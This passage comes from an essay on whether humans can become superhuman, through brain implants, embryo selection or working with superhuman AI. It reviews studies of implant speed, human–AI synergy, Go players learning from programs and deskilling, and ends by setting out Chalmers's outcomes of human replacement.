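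*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski have also challenged the scope of the claim. They argue that the limit of 10 bits per second seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. A gymnast's spinal cord and cerebellum, for example, handle far more. The correction is fair, but it does little to help anyone who hopes to become superhumanly intelligent, because deliberate thought is what they want to speed up.

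### What implants could do by late 2026

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of how a speech implant performs in everyday life. It describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and language models then find the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000.

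He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, with no researchers present, and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. He also kept his full-time job. His earlier methods, a head-controlled mouse and interpreters who were expert at understanding him, gave him fewer than seven words per minute.

When he tried to read sentences aloud from a screen, the software got more than 99% of the words right, at about 31 words per minute. Mouthing them silently was less tiring and faster, at about 50 words per minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. In his own conversations, he marked 53% of sentences as exactly right straight away, corrected another 13%, and rated a further 26% as mostly right. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set up the system, which connects him to a cart of computers by wires through his skin.

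Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes a wireless implant. On 28 October 2026 it announced that a participant in its speech study had reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* that the study will include about six people and mainly measure safety over a year. The commentator 老孙去也 (2026) pointed out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that Neuralink had not made clear whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether the participant chose the words freely. Such details could account for much of the difference between Neuralink's system and the one in the study by Card and colleagues. The man in that study went from about 31 words per minute at over 99% accuracy to about 50 at 96.5% when he mouthed the words silently instead of voicing them.

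Older results were about as fast but much less accurate. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implants, lists one participant who reached 62 words per minute with 23.8% of words wrong and another who reached 78 with 25% wrong.

Other implants decode attempted hand movements. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude and colleagues (2026) had two paralysed people type on a virtual keyboard by trying to move their fingers. The faster one wrote 22 words per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. The other typed 47 characters per minute at 81% accuracy, according to Smithsonian magazine. Two people with similar implants can evidently get very different results, which is a reason for caution about any figure from one person.

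The table converts these speeds into bits per second using Zheng and Meister's formula, at five bits per word and without deducting for errors. The speeds for conversation and smartphone typing come from another review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

| System or activity | Participants | Words per minute | Errors | Bits per second |
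|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, 2023 | 1 | 62 | 23.8% of words | 5.2 |
| Speech implant with a 1,024-word vocabulary, 2023 | 1 | 78 | 25% of words | 6.5 |
| Card and colleagues, daily use | 1 | 56 | 8% of sentences rated incorrect | 4.7 |
| Neuralink, first week | 1 | 75 | 5.8% of words | 6.3 |
| Jude and colleagues, faster typist | 1 of 2 | 22 | 1.6% of words | 1.8 |
| Typing on a smartphone | – | 36 | – | 3 |
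| Skilled typing | – | 120 | – | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | – | 160 | – | 13 |

Larger trials are only now starting. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, which is meant to provide the main evidence for putting a device on the market. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's studies by then. The approval does not cover sale of the implant, and Neuralink did not say how many people would join the trial or how long it would last. People with ALS may be eligible.

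Several companies want to avoid putting electrodes in the brain, which would matter a lot if healthy people ever became customers. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, launched publicly in January 2026 with about $250 million. At launch it had no product, only a research plan to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound. Bridge Neurotech also hopes to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery, and raised $13.5 million in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*.

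Kurzweil advises Subsense, whose design comes closest to the nanorobots he predicted. Users would inhale charged particles through the nose, and a cap with magnetic coils would use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. In September, Oreskovic found the company still experimenting on mice and showing visitors a cap that did not work.

### Restoring an ability and exceeding the normal range

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. He had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years and used a computer with a stick in his mouth. In *The Merge*, Vance calls him the closest thing there is to a cyborg. But Arbaugh hoped to use the implant mostly for things he could do before his accident, such as moving a cursor, sending texts and playing video games. An implant can transform someone's life without bringing them near the limits of human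 ability.

By that standard, every speech implant in the table falls short of ordinary conversation. The man with ALS averages 56 words per minute, which is more than eight times his previous rate but about a third of a healthy speaker's.

Implant users come closer to superhuman performance in cursor control. Neuralink puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second and reports that several participants have exceeded that range. One of them passed 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). This may be the first time an implant user has outperformed people doing the same task the ordinary way, but the task is only pointing at a screen, and the rate is still about what Zheng and Meister report for people at their best in laboratory movement tasks.

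An implant's advantage also depends on the task. On a grid of small squares, Card and colleagues' participant achieved 2.9 bits per second with his implant and 0.8 with an eye tracker. With larger squares, the eye tracker, which needs no surgery, was faster, at 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 for the implant.

Vinge's 1993 essay offers two yardsticks for judging how far there is to go. He thought that a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would be of great use to people who had had strokes, and that a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million. Neuralink's 75 words per minute come to

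75/60 words/s × 5 bits/word = 6.25 bits/s.

That is 1/16 of Vinge's lower figure and 1/160,000 of the higher one. Even if each word were an equally likely pick from the 125,000 in the vocabulary, it would carry log₂ 125,000, or about 17 bits, and the participant would produce only 21 bits per second. Real speech is far more predictable, so the true rate must be lower.

Comparing speech implants with Vinge's figure of a million bits per second is a little unfair, because he was thinking of signals going into the brain through the eye, and speech implants only read signals out. His lower figure of 100 bits per second is more revealing. He proposed it as a modest aid for disabled people, but at five bits per word, filling such a link would take 1,200 words per minute, far faster than any healthy person talks. The link might still be useful for other things, but speech would leave most of its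 capacity unused.

### Would a faster link make people think faster?

Musk argues that people lose most of their thoughts when they try to communicate them. In remarks that Zheng and Meister quote, he said Neuralink was meant to provide a high-bandwidth interface that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". He explained that people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating through the fingers is "just too slow".

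The argument for faster brain interfaces has some force. AI systems exchange information with one another far faster than people can type, so a person who works with them is bound to be the slower partner. With a fast enough link, a person could in principle take part in the machine's reasoning as it happens instead of reading about it later. But that follows only if people form thoughts much faster than they can express them. Otherwise, a faster link would transmit little more than speech or typing already does.

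Zheng and Meister call this belief "the Musk illusion". People could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they feel as if they are having all of them at once, but the thoughts come one at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine lines of play one after another, although they would gain enormously from following many at once. The blindfolded cube-solvers take about as long to study the cube as to solve it, and they would hardly need to if only their hands were slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

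In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains how an interface can improve enormously without raising this rate much. Bandwidth can mean how many signals a device records, how many distinct brain states software can recover from them, or how much a person actually chooses and confirms as their own message. These grow at different rates. Each second, the equipment in the study by Card and colleagues took 30,000 samples from each of 256 electrodes, nearly eight million in total, and turned them into about five bits of speech. It needs that much data to pick out faint signals from noise, but collecting more would mostly reduce errors rather than raise the rate. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics, another implant maker, reports more than 200 bits per second for its device. That figure describes how much the equipment can carry, but a person would still have to think of something to send.

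Jiang adds that as implants improve, it gets harder to separate what the user means to say from their other thoughts. A good enough implant would pick up words that the user considered and rejected, or merely read silently, along with irritation they had decided to keep to themselves. Sorting through these takes time if the user does it, and if software does it, the result may not be what the user would have said.

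Even Matt Angle, the chief executive of the implant company Paradromics, accepts much of this. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he grants that human behaviour runs at roughly 10 to 50 bits per second, which he says seems to undermine stories about transcendence through brain interfaces. He wants high-capacity implants so that paralysed people can experience an activity as well as direct it. Someone who throws a ball into one of two baskets, depending on whether a screen shows a cat or a dog, makes a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could say "left" and have a robot do the rest, but would miss the experience of playing. This is a good argument for richer implants, but it is unrelated to becoming more intelligent.

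Jiang acknowledges a gap in the reply to Musk. Nearly all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster flow of information inside the brain that no one has yet accessed. By Zheng and Meister's figures, people read at 28 to 45 bits per second, so an interface might well raise someone's output to that level. But the hoped-for symbiosis with AI would require at least a thousandfold gain, and nothing in the measurements suggests that the brain has that much unused capacity.

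Kurzweil's version is harder to dismiss than Musk's because it would add thinking capacity outside the skull, not just speed up the output of the existing brain. If the added layers worked as neocortex, the limits of an unaided brain might no longer apply. Nobody can say whether this would happen, because nobody knows why humans think one step at a time. The extra layers might explore a thousand lines of play at once but still have to pass their results to a mind that could attend to only one. Most of the thinking would then happen in the added layers, and the person would be much like someone with a brilliant adviser.

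Existing devices are also unsuited to Kurzweil's purpose. Virtual neurons could take part in a person's thinking only if signals went both ways, and the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* notes that speech implants send nothing back to the brain. Attempts to send detailed information to the brain have had poor results. Zheng and Meister point out that after decades of work on implants in the eye, all the recipients remained legally blind. Simpler signals have worked better. Jiang cites an implant that gave its user a sense of touch, which improved his control of a robotic arm.

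Jiang doubts that anyone could load a skill such as playing the piano directly into the brain, because the skill also depends on the player's own hands, muscles and reflexes, which practice has trained. He leaves open whether an interface could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain. That is the important case for Kurzweil, and there is very little evidence either way so far.

### Enhancement through biology

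Biology offers a way to raise intelligence without linking the brain to a machine. The method closest to practical use is embryo selection. A couple produces several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory tests the embryos' DNA, and the couple chooses the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. The expected gain is roughly the standard deviation among the embryos, which they put at 7.5 IQ points, multiplied by the number of standard deviations the best embryo is likely to be above the mean. For the best of ten embryos, that number is about 1.54, so the gain should be 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points. Choosing from a hundred would raise the total gain to only about 19 points, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the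 best one so far.

Those figures assume that the test reads the relevant genes perfectly, which no test does. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) calculated that the genetic scores available at the time would yield an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. It also found that, in real families with many children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. Scores have improved as genetic databases have grown, but the average gain still cannot exceed what a perfect test would give.

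A gain of 11.5 IQ points would lift an average child above about 78% of the population. That could make a real difference to a child's life, and across a whole country it could produce many more exceptional scientists, but nearly everyone would stay within the present human range. Getting well beyond it would require repeating the selection over many generations. Shulman and Bostrom thought that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add as much as 130 points, though they expected diminishing returns to reduce the total, and IQ scores mean little at that level.

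At 25 to 30 years per generation, ten rounds of embryo selection would take 250 to 300 years. Scientists might greatly shorten this by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of each selected embryo, so that several generations passed in a laboratory dish. No one has yet bred humans this way, and the last embryo would still have to grow up. A child conceived at the end of 2026 will be about 18 in 2045. Even if embryo selection succeeded completely, it would therefore come too late to help with Kurzweil's merger.

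Biology has one clear advantage over implants for a human-centred definition. An enhanced child would do all their thinking with their own brain, so nobody could object that the real intelligence was somewhere else. Drugs or gene therapy for adults would avoid the wait for a new generation, but no known treatment turns an ordinary adult into a genius, let alone a superhuman.

### Is merger a religious hope?

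Critics often compare the singularity to the rapture, when, according to some Protestants, God will take believers up into heaven. In Ken MacLeod's science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character mocks the singularity as "the rapture for nerds." The comparison fits the idea of merging with machines especially well. Kurzweil promises that, within the lifetime of many of his readers, people will overcome the limits of their bodies, perhaps escape death through uploading, and join something vastly greater than themselves.

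The philosopher Diane Proudfoot made a more careful case in *Software Immortals* (2012), an essay in Eden and colleagues' collection. She compared the futurists' promises of digital immortality with religious doctrines of an afterlife, and called the outlook behind them "techno-supernaturalism". Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, attacked the whole idea in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), calling the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple—and wrong". He argued that its grandeur persuades people when they should be asking whether technical progress really works that way.

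The usual reply is that having a motive to believe something doesn't make it false. Fear of death also motivates much of medicine, which often works. The comparison to the rapture is also looser than it seems, because believers expect God to bring the rapture about, whereas Kurzweil expects engineers to build particular devices. He will have been wrong if nothing like his nanorobots is connecting brains to the cloud by the end of the 2030s.

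Motives still matter when a forecast depends on judgement. Someone eager to live forever may be too quick to see a mouse experiment as the beginning of the merger, so readers can reasonably put less trust in that person's timeline. The same applies to companies that sell implants and to critics who would find the prospect distasteful even if it were possible.

Nordmann has a better objection, which does not depend on anyone's motives. *If and Then* (2007) describes how people who speculate about technology tend to begin a sentence with a possibility ("if people could connect their brains to computers") and end it by treating that possibility as something that is coming and demands a response now. Talk of merger often moves in the same way from a paralysed man who can write to his friends again to minds a million times more powerful, although the steps in between, such as a two-way link that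 carries thought, have yet to be invented.

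## How people change by working with superhuman systems

Most people who use a powerful AI system have no implant or edited genes. They read its answers on a screen and type or talk back, as slowly as in any other conversation. If that is enough to make people superhuman, the obstacles to implants and embryo selection hardly matter, and a human-centred singularity could come much sooner. The idea that people could become superhuman this way is older than the technology, and its first advocates disagreed about where it would lead.

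### Symbiosis as a passing stage

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that people and computers would soon work together so closely that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see what they meant. To his embarrassment, he was choosing problems largely by how much clerical work they involved. A machine that did this work would let him attempt different problems as well as finish the old ones sooner.

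Licklider expected people to set the goals, "at least in the early years", and to suggest hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would do the routine work in between. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking eventually, and he called the period of symbiosis before then a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little militarily important thinking before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

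He also described how a partnership could go wrong. In some large control systems of his day, the operators mainly did what the engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines".

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) did not treat the partnership between people and computers as temporary. He thought people had always relied on aids to think, including artifacts such as pencils, a language that divides the world into concepts, methods for tackling problems, and training in all of these. He treated the trained person and these aids as one system, and argued that a small improvement to any part can change the rest. For example, he imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. It would change how people compose text, because they could start with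 a disorderly outpouring and rearrange it later.

Engelbart wanted researchers to use each gain in effectiveness to achieve the next, which is a human version of Good's feedback loop. But he did not expect anyone's native intelligence to rise. He wrote that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system that the person is part of. Anyone who defines the singularity by what happens to humans therefore has to decide whether a superhuman system with a person in it counts as a superhuman person.

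### Can a mind include a machine?

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the information plays the same role in both lives.

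If they are right, it doesn't much matter whether a device is inside the skull. They compare a player who rotates shapes on a screen by pressing a button with one whose neural implant does the same calculation, and see no good reason to count only the implant as part of the player's thinking. The slow link between person and machine doesn't rule out counting the machine either. Someone whose brain had a poor connection to its own memory would still have beliefs, as long as they could recall things without much difficulty.

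Clark and Chalmers count an external resource as part of a person's mind only under certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it whenever it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, trusts that information automatically, and wrote it down after accepting it as true. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary, and they think the Internet would usually fail several of these tests.

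A chatbot on a phone can now meet the first two criteria for a devoted user. It fails the fourth whenever it produces something new, because the user cannot have already accepted that answer. The third creates a problem, because the more readily people trust a chatbot, the better it qualifies as part of their minds, and the less likely they are to notice its mistakes.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) argued that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature, and that fears about AI resemble Plato's worry that writing would ruin memory. But he thought people would have to learn when to trust AI. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, put generative AI in a category between extending one's mind and creating something by one's own intention. That seems about right for a person who asks for a paragraph,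 dislikes it, asks again and keeps the third version, because the person steers the result but doesn't generate it.

Having access to an answer is different from understanding it. A student who can get a correct proof in seconds may be unable to explain why a step is necessary or adapt the proof to a slightly different problem. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) warn that generative AI is likely to substitute for students' thinking, which could leave them passive.

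A better way to test people's understanding than taking the machine away is to leave it in place and check whether they contribute anything, for example by catching its errors. If the machine were taken away, Clark and Chalmers could fairly reply that people also do badly when they lose part of their brain.

Writers also disagree about whether the person or the machine is at the centre of the partnership. Clark holds that human thinking remains "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, a review of the debate, challenges this by describing machine systems that use people as a resource. Licklider had seen the same possibility in his control rooms.

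### Two ways to measure a partnership

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, separate two measures that are easy to confuse. Augmentation means that the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. Synergy means that they do better than either could alone. If H, A and P are the scores of the human, the AI and the pair,

augmentation = P − H, and synergy = P − max(H, A).

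Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI system 85%, and the two together 80%. This is augmentation without synergy, because the pair is ten percentage points more accurate than the doctor alone but five points less accurate than the AI alone. The table compares this example with two real tasks from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
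|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary diagnosis | 70% | 85% | 80% | +10 | −5 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The AI was equally accurate on the birds and the reviews, and people used the same interface for both. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The people judging reviews were only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

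Their meta-analysis covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in units of the typical spread between participants. On average, human-AI pairs did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but somewhat worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.23). Pairs outperformed the better partner when that was the person (g = 0.46) and did worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54). They also did worse than the better partner on tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options. They seemed to do better on tasks that involved creating something, but only 34 results covered such tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance.

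Most of these studies predate today's AI, and they took place in laboratories, where people usually made the final decision. They also leave out tasks that neither partner could do alone, a serious omission when the subject is superhuman ability. Still, the pattern is a bad sign for human partners as AI improves.

When the pair has to choose between the human's answer and the AI's, synergy cannot exceed the AI's error rate, because the pair can improve on the AI only in cases the AI gets wrong. If the doctor and the AI in the imaginary case make mistakes independently, at least one is right in 1 − 0.30 × 0.15, or 95.5%, of cases, so a perfect judge of whom to trust would achieve far more than 80%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, however, synergy cannot exceed one percentage point, and a doctor who wrongly overrules the AI in 2% of cases cancels any possible gain.

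The limit doesn't apply to open-ended work. A novelist or a scientist can combine ideas instead of picking one of two answers, and can choose which questions to pursue. If people remain useful partners to superhuman systems, it will probably be in this kind of work, which the experiments cover least.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment gave people a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and never told them whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy was clearly negative when people received the AI's explanations without feedback (g = −0.31). It tended to be positive when they received both (g = 0.3), though the range of plausible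 values included zero. No experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, as long as they had useful signals to learn from. This is sensible and would raise a pair's score. But someone who follows the AI every time gets exactly the AI's score, so there is no synergy and the person has become unnecessary.

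Working with a highly capable system sometimes doesn't augment people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a comparison group using whatever they normally would at home. The users often left out important details or overlooked a good suggestion. The models were older, and a newer model might ask better questions.

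### What superhuman programs did to Go and chess players

Board games are a better guide to the future than most workplaces because machines overtook people at them years ago. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and soon afterwards every Go player could use strong programs for free.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*. They analyzed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had tried in the same position before. They played these games without a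 program's help, so any improvement came from what they had learned beforehand.

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a 2025 blog post by a competitive Go player, disputes the finding. The Go teacher Vazquez Nuñez (2026) gives the main objection in *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*: players have improved only in the first 60 moves, where they can repeat memorised sequences, and play no better than before once each game has become unique and the decisive fighting starts.

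That is a good reason to doubt that players understand the game more deeply, but it doesn't prove that they have only memorised moves. A reader of the post suggested that the opening may be where the machines found the most knowledge that people can use. Players have also always learned openings from stronger players, often copying them before understanding them. In either case the improvement is real, but narrower than the average suggests.

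Lee thinks people have improved. He described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, today's leading player, as the difference between heaven and earth, according to *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026). He said Go shows how quickly human ability rises when people study and understand AI. Lee is well placed to judge, but a retired champion's praise for one younger player doesn't show how much of the gap is due to AI and how much to talent.

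In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He lost the first. He won the second by four and a half points after nearly five hours, with a two-stone handicap, meaning he began with two stones already on the board. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reported that no one had beaten KataGo in an official game before. He also won the third game, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). Shin played well, and the Korean press celebrated a triumph for human intelligence, but his first win came with a head start, even though he was the best player in the world and had been learning from superhuman programs for ten years.

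Researchers have tried to teach people a chess program's ideas directly. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without studying human games. They searched for patterns in its internal calculations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only the concepts that helped a weaker program choose better moves and that seemed to be absent from human games. Then they gave four grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

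The study tested only four people, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers also chose concepts that a student could learn, so the result does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge lies beyond human reach. Even so, this is about the best evidence that people can learn something from a superhuman system and then use it unaided. It also counts against Vinge's comparison of humans trying to understand posthuman affairs to a flatworm listening to opera, because a flatworm cannot be taught to understand opera.

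Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, played the first prominent chess match between human-computer teams in 1998, against Veselin Topalov. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. When both men could consult a computer, the result was 3–3, because the computers removed Kasparov's advantage in calculation. In a 2005 tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, two amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with a computer could matter more than skill at chess.

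That tournament, which people still quote as proof that humans and machines do best together, took place when programs made mistakes that a careful person could find. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days over each move, nearly every game now ends in a draw. The human partner has very little left to correct, as one would expect if synergy cannot exceed the machine's error rate. In chess, the interim Licklider predicted lasted perhaps twenty years.

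### What people lose

In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four centres in Poland who examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres began to use an AI system that points out suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

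That is a drop of about a fifth, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 of these procedures. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed, and the doctors' workload may have changed too. Allowing for chance alone, the true drop could be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost any skill. They may only have stopped looking so hard because they were used to having help, in which case the effect might soon wear off.

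Randomised experiments on students give firmer evidence, though about learning a skill, not losing one. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey into groups for several mathematics lessons. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot got 48% better marks on the practice problems than those who had only their books and notes, but 17% worse marks on an exam taken afterwards without AI. Another group used a chatbot that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full answers. Their practice marks were 127% better than those of the students without AI, and their exam marks were about the same. The harm therefore depended on how the tool worked, but even the version that prevented it did not make students better at mathematics, at least in one school over a short period.

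Adults learning a trade can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who had an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher than those who let it write the code. That may be because explanations help, or because people who want explanations learn more anyway.

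Studies of mental effort are harder to interpret. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) measured the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with a chatbot, with a search engine, or with neither. The chatbot group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and after the first session 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in. Headlines about damaged brains went well beyond these findings. Reduced mental activity is not in itself evidence of damage, since people also do less mental work when they use a calculator for long division. The sample was also small for the final session, in which the groups swapped tools, because only 18 people returned.

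Vazquez Nuñez describes how people can fail to notice that they are not learning. When a Go school opened online during the pandemic, the teachers found that about half of the students had secretly used AI in at least one practice game, although no prize was at stake. Many had a program open on a second screen and glanced at it when they got stuck. They insisted afterwards that they had stayed in control and that the program had only helped them carry out their own ideas. The account is anecdotal, as Vazquez Nuñez acknowledges, and students who cheat are not typical of people who use AI openly. But a correct move usually looks obvious once someone points it out, so it is easy to mistake recognising a good answer for being able to find one.

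AI has also begun to affect how people talk. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, examined about 280,000 videos of talks from academic YouTube channels. In the 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, speakers used words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", up to about 50% more than before. Some speakers may have been reading scripts edited by ChatGPT, but a later version of the study added hundreds of thousands of podcast episodes, which makes this less likely to explain the whole increase. People constantly pick up words from each other, so this change is hardly a break in human history, but it is unusual for so many people to pick up the same words from one source at the same time.

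The effect may go beyond vocabulary. Gesnot (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, cites an experiment in which Indian writers drifted towards Western norms when they accepted suggestions from a Western language model. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories. Readers found the stories by people who received ideas from AI more creative, but those stories were also more alike. In both experiments the AI supplied some of the text or ideas, so the writers themselves may not have changed. But in an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), volunteers in a simulated medical task took advice from a biased AI system and kept making its kind of mistake after the advice stopped. That experiment covered only a short exercise, and nobody has shown that such habits persist for months.

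### More capable, more dependent or changed in kind

Whether people have become more capable depends on what they can do without the machine. By this standard, Go professionals are better at openings than their predecessors, and the four grandmasters probably learned something they could use. The Turkish students are the clearest case of dependence, because their work improved while they had the chatbot but their unaided mathematics suffered.

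Depending on a technology can be worth the loss of a skill. Few people can still recite long poems from memory, as many could before printing, but most would not give up books to regain that ability. Dependence is a bigger problem when the person's job is to check the machine. A doctor who misses more growths when working alone may also be less likely to catch one that the AI misses. The discussion of replacement covers how society as a whole might lose control in this way and what has already happened to mathematicians.

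People in these studies who learned from a superhuman program still perform well below it when unaided. Their ability is within the previous human range or slightly beyond it. None of them has changed in kind or shows anything like Vinge's strong superhumanity.

Engelbart could reply that this is the wrong place to look for the change, because the amplified intelligence was always supposed to belong to the system. Many people with a laptop can now produce work that no unaided human could match, and if the laptop counts as part of them, they are already superhuman. Even on this view, the person has to contribute something. If a pair does no better than the AI would alone, calling it a superhuman person credits the human with the machine's work. A human-centred definition that counts extended minds therefore needs a condition like synergy, or it will include anyone who can operate an AI.

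Most of this evidence also covers very short periods. Engelbart expected the large gains to come when people rebuilt their methods, language and training around new tools, as they did over generations with writing. An experiment that lasts an hour can't detect such gains, and no one has yet grown up with a superhuman system that can discuss any subject. Professional Go players have had about a decade to learn from superhuman programs. They have adopted new openings, but the best player still needs a two-stone handicap against the programs.

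## Replacement, and where augmentation turns into it

Writers on the singularity often use "replacement" to describe what happens once a human partner adds nothing to what the machine can do alone. They use the word for three different possible outcomes: humans die out; humans survive but lose control of events or their economic role; or minds that people regard as their descendants succeed them.

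Whether the spread of machines counts as succession depends partly on the observer's attitude. One person might see the machines as invaders, while another sees the same machines as humanity's descendants. Succession can therefore accompany either extinction or loss of control, and a definition of the singularity based only on "replacement" leaves open whether anyone has to die.

The philosopher David Chalmers, co-author of *The Extended Mind*, saw four possible places for humans in a world with superhuman machines. The table compares them with the three kinds of replacement.

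| Chalmers's outcome | What happens to humans | Kind of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | They die out | Extinction, and also succession if people regard the machines as their heirs |
| Isolation | They live apart from the machines, with little or no contact | Loss of control over everything outside their own territory |
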